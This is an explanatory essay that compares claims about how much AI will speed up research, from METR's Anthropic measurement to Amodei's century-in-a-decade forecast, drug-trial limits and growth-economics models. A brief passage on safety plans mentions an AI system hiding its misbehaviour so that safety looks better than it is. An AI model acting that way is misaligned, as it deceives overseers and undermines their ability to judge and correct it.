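# Numerical claims about how much AI will speed up research, in developers' plans and safety essays

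## What an acceleration claim states and how to read it

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, and several aim to automate AI research altogether. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the heads of two such companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher, a system that can carry out research projects itself, by 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Developers, forecasters and writers on AI safety also estimate how many times faster research will go once AI does much of it. They use these estimates to argue about future medicine, when far more capable AI will arrive, and whether safety work can keep up.

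Three of these numbers show the difficulty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that AI could fit a century of biology into a decade, a tenfold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimate that an AI better than the best human AI researcher would make AI software progress 25 times as fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

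The figures of ten, 25 and two use different units, so a reader has to know each unit before comparing them. Amodei's ten is an average over ten years for a whole science, including its laboratories and clinical trials. The 25 is a rate at one moment and covers only the software side of AI. METR's two covers everything that makes Anthropic's models better, including more computing power. METR's figure therefore doesn't show that the world has gone a fifth of the way to Amodei's prediction.

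### Four units

A compression claim is a statement that N years of progress at a past rate will take M years. This is an average speed-up of N/M over the period, so four years of progress in six months is a speed-up of eight. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take only months. Very different paths can lead to the same average. Research that runs at five times the old pace for half a year and 25 times for the other half produces 15 years of progress in one year, the same as a steady speed-up of 15.

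The progress multiplier is a rate that applies only to algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Many writers call this software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by imagining two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic work and one that is not allowed to. Neither version may greatly increase its computing power. The multiplier is the number of weeks the project without AI needs to match one week of progress by the project with it. At a multiplier of 25, the project with AI makes a year of unaided algorithmic progress in about two weeks.

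Labour uplift is how much faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now produce with it. Someone who finishes in one week with AI what used to take three has an uplift of 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She warns against picturing each researcher replaced by a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one.

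Output counts can overstate how much AI speeds up work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But coding is only part of the job. If it took 24 hours of a 40-hour week and AI made it eight times faster, the same week's work would take 19 hours, an uplift of about 2.1. In all of Kwa's models, the uplift from coding agents alone is more than twofold, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. He adds that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

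Overall capabilities progress is the rate at which models improve from all causes, including more computing power. Suppose training compute (the computing power spent on training a model) triples every year, and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves. Together they give a ninefold gain a year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain a year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate in a single year. In this example, doubling overall progress requires tripling algorithmic progress.

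Cotra applies the same reasoning to Anthropic and gets a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one input to algorithmic progress. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9. The same company in the same month could therefore be described by a factor of 2, 3 or 9. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger change than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive.

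### Five questions to ask of a number

Besides the unit, a reader needs to know what speeds up, the baseline for comparison, when the speedup starts, how long it lasts, and which inputs stay fixed.

It matters which field an acceleration claim covers, because AI can speed up more of the work in some fields than in others. A biologist waits for cells to grow and patients to recover, while someone testing an algorithm waits for a computer. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, as an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make safety look better than it is. A multiplier for algorithms is therefore weak evidence about alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Claims about AI capabilities can also be narrow in scope. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la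 IA* (2026) reports that METR limited its finding to well-defined tasks and cautioned that its main index, which covers work that is easy to check, might overstate the real improvement.

The baseline for an acceleration claim is either a past period or a case without AI. METR's estimate used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If models gained 10 points a year on average in the past, 14 in their best sustained stretch and 20 now, the rate of progress has doubled relative to the average but risen by about 40% relative to the best stretch.

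Comparing current progress with what it would be without AI excludes the effects of other changes over the same period. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate.

Many claims start from a milestone instead of a calendar date. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25 applies once a superhuman AI researcher exists, so if that happens three years later than expected, the 25 also applies three years later. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra writes that changing a milestone's definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Her own test for full automation of AI research is that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a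 cut-off she calls "pretty arbitrary". Lifland and colleagues' test for a superhuman AI researcher is roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A company could pass these two tests at different times.

Total progress depends on both the rate and how long it lasts. A 25-fold rate that lasts two weeks yields about one year of progress, while a tenfold rate that lasts a decade yields a century. Keeping up a high rate is also harder than reaching it, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra argues that the labour uplift therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and she estimates that after several months of faster progress at Anthropic the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold. She notes that Anthropic staff report about twelvefold, but that agreement should not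 count for much because METR, according to Infobae, regarded the staff's answers in informal polls as very weak evidence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out any large increase in computing power on either side of their comparison. A real company keeps buying more, so METR measured Anthropic while its compute was growing and then had to show separately that faster growth in compute was not the cause of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that it was not.

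Once the inputs are known, an algorithmic multiplier can be roughly converted into an overall one. In the earlier example, compute and algorithms contribute equally to overall progress. If algorithmic progress becomes 25 times as fast and compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress becomes (25 + 1)/2 = 13 times as fast. The comparison with METR is then about 13 against two for overall progress, and 25 against three for algorithmic progress. A different split between compute and algorithms would change both comparisons.

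### Goals, forecasts, thresholds, requirements and measurements

People often use the word "target" for five different kinds of statement.

A goal is something a company intends to achieve. For example, The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher model by March 2028. That description doesn't include a speed-up, so a reader who wants to estimate one has to make assumptions about how good the system will be and how many copies will run.

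A forecast is a judgement about what will happen, and the forecaster may not want it to happen. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and in the same post they call for an urgent pause or slowdown. Forecasts also change. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had earlier given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but after METR's report the whole group thought one likely in 2027. In a disclaimer to their 2025 multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

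A threshold is a line that obliges a developer to act once it is crossed. Anthropic sets one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which lays out its safety commitments. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the line as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version, Anthropic commits at that point to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. By choosing twofold, Anthropic is not predicting that progress will double or saying that it should. Whether Anthropic has reached the line is disputed. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it has, while the company stated in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently" do so.

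A requirement is the speed-up that a safety plan needs in order to work, whether or not anyone thinks it is achievable. It is easy to confuse with a forecast, but a hundredfold speed-up in alignment research makes the prospects for safety look better when someone forecasts it and worse when a plan requires it.

A measurement is an estimate, from data, of what has already happened. The Indian Express reports that METR found growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index to be 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader conclusion, "about twice", has a wider range of 1.3 to 3 and depends partly on judgement. Outsiders can check only some of that judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

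### Why safety plans need a speed-up

Speed-up requirements exist because many safety plans count on AI to do a large part of the alignment research. These plans depend on an early window when AI is good enough to do useful safety research and people still think it is safe to rely on. Humans have to do the work themselves before the window opens, and after it closes they would be asking systems they no longer trust how to make AI trustworthy. The plan succeeds only if s × w ≥ L, where s is the average speed-up, w is the length of the window in years, and L is the remaining work, measured in years at the ordinary pace.

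If ten years of alignment work remain at the ordinary pace and the window lasts one year, the research has to average ten times that pace. If the speed-up arrives six months late, researchers will have done half a year of work by then, and the other nine and a half years must fit into six months, which requires 19 times the ordinary pace. If it arrives nine months late, the required pace is 37 times the ordinary one. If the pace instead climbs steadily from the ordinary level over the full year, it has to reach 19 times that level by the end.

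These are speed-ups in finished research, and the labour uplift needed to produce them might be much larger. If alignment work depends on experiment compute as heavily as Cotra assumes for algorithmic work, a tenfold speed-up requires a hundredfold labour uplift with no extra compute, or a 25-fold uplift with four times the compute. Alignment research that consists mostly of thinking and writing would need a smaller uplift.

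Nobody knows the length of the window in advance. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi warns against plans that assume more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would leave, and against plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later. The window also shrinks as AI research speeds up because, as Rodriguez describes, each model helps to build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe. If the step from "useful for safety research" to "no longer safe to rely on" would take two years at the old pace of capabilities progress, then at twice that pace the window lasts one year, and fitting ten years of alignment work into it requires a tenfold speed-up. At five times the old pace, the window lasts just under five months, and the same work requires a 25-fold speed-up.

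## Essays that argue for a century of science in a decade

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years without AI. The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer.

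Amodei argues for a tenfold speed-up, which fits both 50 years of progress in five and 100 years in ten. But his ranges also allow 50 years in ten, which is fivefold, and 100 years in five, which is twentyfold. He moves between these readings. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century", meaning a whole century of progress within a few years, and for neuroscience he writes of 100 years in 5 to 10, which is ten- to twentyfold.

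Amodei also lists what such a century might contain, while warning that the list isn't based on a rigorous method. It includes treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths. He puts the recent decline in cancer death rates at about 2% a year. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in almost 150 years, so a 95% fall in ten years would mean progress about 15 times as fast.

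### From a "country of geniuses" to tenfold

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do from a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

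He thinks such a country would neither transform the world in days nor add very little. Hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run, but he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would speed up progress. To find an answer in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a field that is short of something else gains little from more intelligence. He therefore asks how much faster work in each field would go with more intelligence and everything else unchanged, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence".

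Amodei names five things that can hold intelligence back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
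- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Erasing a bit of information, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones, though physical laws will stay fixed. The list helps to organise the question, but it contains no quantities, so it can't be used to tell whether the speed-up would be threefold, tenfold or fiftyfold.

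Amodei bases the number on a claim about how biology advances. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers. He expects AI to supply these researchers by acting as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells robots or people to run them and invents new ways of measuring. Many biologists doubt that AI will change much, because it can analyse data better but can't improve the data, and Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI only as a tool for analysis.

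His reasons come from the history of the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Successful projects were often small and looked unpromising at first. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. He cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes much better than earlier methods did, as a proof of principle.

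These observations are evidence that talent matters, but they are examples chosen by a former biologist, not a systematic count. Delays also look more avoidable in hindsight. The 25-year gap before CRISPR editing doesn't show how much of the wait was for a clever idea and how much was for other results that the idea needed. The examples are consistent with either a threefold or a thirtyfold gain. The rate of one discovery a year, the share of more than half and the tenfold increase are all Amodei's judgement, and he calls the tenfold increase "my guess".

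Ten times as many major discoveries also may not mean ten times as much progress. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. If they account for 80%, it is 8.2 times as fast. Amodei reaches a factor of ten by assuming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries. That assumption is more plausible for laboratory work, where a new tool can spread quickly, than for testing drugs on patients.

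He also explains why he doesn't choose a hundredfold speed-up. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, although both would require an average speed-up of at least 100. In his view, research has a fixed delay because scientists have to go through a minimum number of rounds of experiment and equipment design, but they can run many projects at once. He thinks one year is too short for those rounds, so his tenfold estimate applies only over a window of several years.

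Amodei accepts in a footnote that powerful AI will probably soon build something far more capable than a country of geniuses, which could make a tenfold speedup seem too low. He expects this to add less to science than people might imagine, because limits other than intelligence will by then determine how fast research goes.

### One drug from discovery to approval

Those limits are easiest to see in drug development. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives typical lengths for the three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and takes up to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years.

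The drug in the table takes ten years in all. The trial lengths fall within the FDA's ranges, but the lengths of the animal tests and the regulator's review are assumptions.

| Stage | Years | What can shorten it | What sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from biological target to candidate drug | 4 | AI design and screening of molecules | Making and testing the molecules |
| Animal tests | 0.5 | Better cell models or simulations | How fast animals react |
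| Phase 1 | 0.5 | Better predictions of safe doses | Time for side effects to appear |
| Phase 2 | 1.5 | Drugs with larger effects | How fast the disease changes |
| Phase 3 | 3 | Drugs with larger effects | How fast the disease changes |
| Regulator's review | 0.5 | Priority for promising drugs | Checking the evidence |

AI has already shortened drug discovery. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a treatment for a lung-scarring disease that went from target to candidate in 18 months, when traditional methods would have taken three to four years. It was the first drug with both an AI-found target and an AI-designed molecule to complete a Phase 2a trial. The drug developer Insilico Medicine has announced a larger time saving for a cancer drug, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months* (2026). Finding the compound took its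 team about six months, but this stage can traditionally take over four years. That drug had not yet reached human trials, and the comparison comes from the announcement.

If discovery in the example fell from four years to six months and nothing else changed, the drug would take 6.5 years instead of ten, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if discovery took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7 times. To develop the drug ten times as fast, a company would have to finish all the stages in one year.

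Amodei thinks a year is achievable. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it helps. Better drugs would need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and in his opinion should have approved in about two.

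The vaccines show that the later stages can be much shorter, but they were a favourable case. During a pandemic, enough volunteers catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works. A drug for a disease that develops over ten years can't be tested that quickly, however well it is designed. Amodei acknowledges this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes that better animal and cell models will reduce the need for repeated human trials. He also concedes that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, they might not know it yet.

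A second fast case, also involving COVID-19, is the drug Mprosevir from Westlake University in China. The university says the drug took three and a half years to go from discovery of the candidate to the end of clinical trials, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. An AI model narrowed more than 100 promising molecules to nine in a few days, and six of the nine performed well in tests. The university's account has no comparison with the same project done without AI, and China's regulator has approved the drug only conditionally.

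A field can speed up more than any single drug does if many drugs are developed at once, and Amodei relies on this kind of parallel work. If AI started ten times as many drugs from the first day, while drugs already in development kept arriving at the old pace, the gain would depend on how long each new drug took. At 6.5 years each, a decade would yield 6.5 ordinary years of new medicines and then 3.5 years at ten times the pace, or about 41 years' worth. At one year each, it would yield 91 years' worth. Over five years, the drugs that take 6.5 years would add nothing because none would have finished. So without much shorter trials, AI-designed drugs can't produce the speedup Amodei describes in five years, the short end of his range.

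Ten times as many drugs would also need ten times as many trial patients, unless trials get smaller or more drugs succeed. On the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2 and 25–30% of those pass Phase 3, so six or seven of every 100 that start pass all three. Early results suggest that AI might improve these odds. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, against 29% across the industry. If that held and the other phases stayed the same, the same number of trials would produce about 55% more drugs. PYMNTS notes that the clinical data are limited, and Singh considers clinical success rates a problem that AI hasn't yet solved. The lung trial he describes had only 71 patients.

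By October 2026 no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Even if it is approved, people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Drug companies also seem cautious. Singh found that in several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion, the buyers paid only 2% up front and tied the rest to results.

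Regulators can save time without AI. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity* (2026), the FDA fast-tracked six therapies between December 2025 and early January 2026 through priority review and a new voucher scheme, and issued the scheme's first approval in that period. But abolishing review would save only six months of the example's ten years.

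### From biology to the whole economy

Amodei widened his claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI. It appeared on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei writes that if people deal with the main risks, they will likely get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". He drops the range of 5 to 10 years and extends the claim from biology and medicine to science and the economy. He gives no new derivation in that passage. He also mentions the possibility of "a century of medical progress in a few years", which would be more than a tenfold speedup.

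His own growth figures imply less than a century of economic progress in a decade, if normal growth is 2% a year. In the same essay he recalls his earlier suggestion that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. An economy that grows 2% a year becomes about 7.2 times as large in a century. Ten years of growth at 10% make it 2.6 times as large, equal to 48 years of growth at 2%, and ten years at 20% make it 6.2 times as large, equal to 92 years.

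Discoveries also take time to become products. Techno-Science, a science news site, points out that a new material with remarkable properties still needs engineers to make it cheap, durable and safe, and then factories to produce it. Amodei allows for some of this delay in a footnote, writing that many of AI's effects on society may come a few years after the technology itself.

### Counting research effort

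MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect a century of progress in a decade, for technology as a whole. They worry that human decisions would not speed up to match. If the past century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They estimate the speed-up by calculating how fast total research effort will grow, leaving aside what very clever researchers could discover.

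Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate from trends up to early 2025 that the number of AI researchers developers can run grows 25-fold a year. Each year developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold. Together these raise effective training compute more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the cost of running a model of fixed ability therefore falls tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models also grows 2.5-fold a year, which gives the 25-fold figure.

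MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort. They get 600 by dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. The doubling times differ less, by a factor of roughly 80, with AI effort doubling about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years.

Growth in AI research effort makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. It starts to dominate once AI contributes as much as humans, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible within a few years. After that, the change would be quick. An AI workforce equivalent to 100,000 human researchers, growing 25-fold a year, would match the world's ten million researchers in about 17 months.

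More research effort doesn't bring progress in proportion, partly because ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. They build this into a standard equation from growth economics:

g = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplicated work, since twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The exponent −2.4 makes each advance harder than the last.

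Under this equation, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast. It must then grow 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires about 620 times as much research effort by the end, or close to one doubling a year.

Even the paper's conservative scenario supplies far more research effort than required. It assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers only when training runs can no longer get bigger, that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and that other gains slow down. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade, which the equation converts to more than 300 years of progress. A later passage puts the conservative increase at ten billion-fold, which would also be more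 than enough.

The equation counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design far better experiments, replace some with simulations and learn more from old data, while companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and robots. To allow for these limits, they raise the required increase in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The extra factor of ten is a judgement, and it assumes that enough additional thinking can always make up for scarce experiments.

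In a footnote to the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where AI first does the work that many researchers can do at once, so that each further researcher has less to contribute. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this assumption "the case no longer seems clear". Their conclusion that a century in a decade is more likely than not depends heavily on whether extra thinking keeps its value.

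Noahpinion, an economics blog, is more optimistic about finding new ideas. It cites research by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute much of the decline in American research productivity to the growth of the profession, which drew in less able researchers and lowered average ability by 37–53%. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability in this way, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse also make. If AI researchers also lost nothing to duplicated work, the required increase in research effort would fall from about 620-fold to about 290-fold.

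Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up the thinking part of biology first. Noahpinion describes an OpenAI project in which thousands of AI agents analysed how switching off genes affects cells across the mouse brain. The research team estimated that people would need months to a year to work through the same analysis and literature one gene disruption at a time. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and proposed new ones, but biologists still have to test the new ones in experiments. Noahpinion calls such results "very minor, preliminary efforts".

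MacAskill and Moorhouse's predicted century of progress is also an average over all fields. They write that it could happen with no progress in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. They expect drug development to be one of the slower areas. Their estimate could therefore be right even if Amodei's forecast for medicine is wrong, so their agreement on "a century in a decade" adds little support to his claim.

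### A decade in a year, or a month

Sam Altman has mentioned larger numbers with much less support. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he writes that if people can do "a decade’s worth of research in a year, or a month", progress will obviously look quite different. A decade in a year is a tenfold speed-up, and a decade in a month is 120-fold. The sentence is conditional, gives no date, and comes just after a remark about using AI to do faster AI research, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast about all of science. He had sounded firmer a few months earlier, when he predicted that each year would be as revolutionary as a decade, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024).

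The only measure of speed Altman offers nearby is that scientists report being two or three times as productive as before AI, which is an uplift to labour. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes for AI research, that uplift would speed up algorithmic progress by only 1.4 to 1.7 times when compute stays fixed. On the same assumption, doing a decade of research in a year would need a hundredfold uplift, and doing it in a month would need a 14,400-fold one. Altman also describes feedback loops, such as robots that build more robots and data centres. These are a reason to expect faster progress, but he doesn't estimate how much faster.

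He imagines that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Amodei uses particle physics as his example of a field that lacks data, where even a superintelligence might not do much better until someone builds a bigger accelerator.

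## Models that turn faster researchers into faster progress

AI research also depends on computing power, so researchers who work ten times as fast don't improve models ten times as fast. Under the assumptions in a post Cotra published in November 2026, models would improve about twice as fast. She started from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and worked out how large a labour uplift would explain it.

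### From overall progress back to the researcher

Because gains from training compute and from algorithms multiply, their doublings add up. If each doubles twice in a year, that makes four doublings in all. Let s be the share of these doublings that comes from algorithms, and P the progress multiplier. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

M = (1 − s) + s × P

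The multiplier behind a given overall speed-up is therefore

P = 1 + (M − 1)/s

For overall progress to double, P has to be 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. These values of P match the two ends of Cotra's first estimate.

The share s is moderately uncertain. Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that software had driven about half of the previous five years' progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress run from threefold a year for the first stage of training alone to tenfold for all stages together. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms supply 42% of progress at the low estimate and 60% at the high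 one, and doubling the overall pace takes a multiplier of 3.4 or 2.7 respectively.

The overall speed-up matters more. When s is 0.5, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for M gives multipliers from 1.6 to 5. Counting only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7, gives a multiplier of 2.4.

Cotra gets from the multiplier to the labour uplift, U, with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. It makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to

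labour^b × (experiment compute)^(1 − b)

where b is the weight of labour, a number between 0 and 1. If AI speeds up the researchers and the company has no more experiment compute than it would have had anyway, then P = U^b. Turned round, this is

U = P^(1/b)

Cotra's squaring rule, which turns multipliers of 2 to 3 into uplifts of 4 to 9, is the case where b = 1/2. Because b is in the exponent, a modest change to it changes the result a lot. The last column of the table shows the result of running the chain forwards with s = 1/2.

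| Weight of labour (b) | Uplift needed for P = 2 | Uplift needed for P = 3 | Overall speed-up from a tenfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

One argument supports the top row. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its weight, since otherwise the company could do more research by moving money from one input to another. They cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That share is only a rough guide to b, because it reflects what companies believed about the value of staff and chips, and those beliefs may have been wrong.

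The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported can't settle the matter. That uplift would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast if b is a third, 2.2 times if b is a half and 3.1 times if b is two-thirds. METR's range includes the first two speedups and falls just short of the third.

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that extra labour always helps, however scarce experiments are. Davidson describes a more pessimistic view, common among economists, that some other input becomes the bottleneck. In the extreme version of this view, no amount of thinking could speed up progress more than two- or threefold. A simple version replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute. A tenfold uplift then makes algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast, and an infinite uplift only doubles the speed. If s is one half, overall progress could be at most 1.5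 times as fast.

If AI alone has already raised Anthropic's pace 1.7-fold, that version of the model is too pessimistic, unless experiment compute also started growing faster. But the same evidence doesn't rule out a somewhat higher ceiling, which Anthropic would reach later. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labour can substitute for experiment compute.

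### Ideas that get harder to find

The uplift of 4 to 9 would only be enough to start the faster pace. Cotra raises it to about 10 to allow for several months of using up easy ideas, but she calls that figure very uncertain.

A rough calculation shows where a number like that could come from. Economists measure how quickly ideas get harder by the return to research, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of the research effort that sustains it

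Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. At r = 1, a company that wants algorithms to improve twice as fast must also make its research effort grow twice as fast. After five months at that pace, it needs about 1.6 times the effort it would otherwise have had. If only labour can supply the extra effort, and labour has a weight of a half, the uplift has to rise by a factor of 1.6 squared, or about 2.5, which takes it from the original 4 to 10.

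Cotra's tenfold estimate is easy to reproduce from the low end of her range, but not from the high end. With a multiplier of 3 over the same five months, the necessary uplift rises from 9 to about 56, or to about 22 if ideas get harder to find only half as fast. The close match between her estimate and the staff's answers therefore depends on choosing a low multiplier or a short period, or on assuming that ideas get harder to find more slowly.

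### When software progress could feed itself

The models so far treat AI as a fixed boost to human researchers. If AI did all the research, each improvement in software would also enlarge or improve the research workforce, which could then find the next improvement sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this loop could keep speeding up if the number of computer chips stayed fixed.

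Their argument starts with the size of the AI workforce. They expect that soon after AI can do all of AI research, a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In his 2023 talk, Davidson gave a toy calculation in which the chips used to train such a system could run it 40 million times a second, with each run producing one small step of thought. Even if it took 1,000 steps to match one second of an expert's work, the chips would do the work of 40,000 experts, while the leading companies then had only hundreds of people working on their best models.

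He concluded that software progress might become ten times as fast, so that a decade of algorithmic gains would take a year. On Cotra's weights, that requires a hundredfold uplift to labour. Increasing the number of researchers a hundredfold, from 400 to 40,000, gives a smaller uplift than that. If algorithms supply half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, tenfold software progress would mean only 5.5-fold overall progress.

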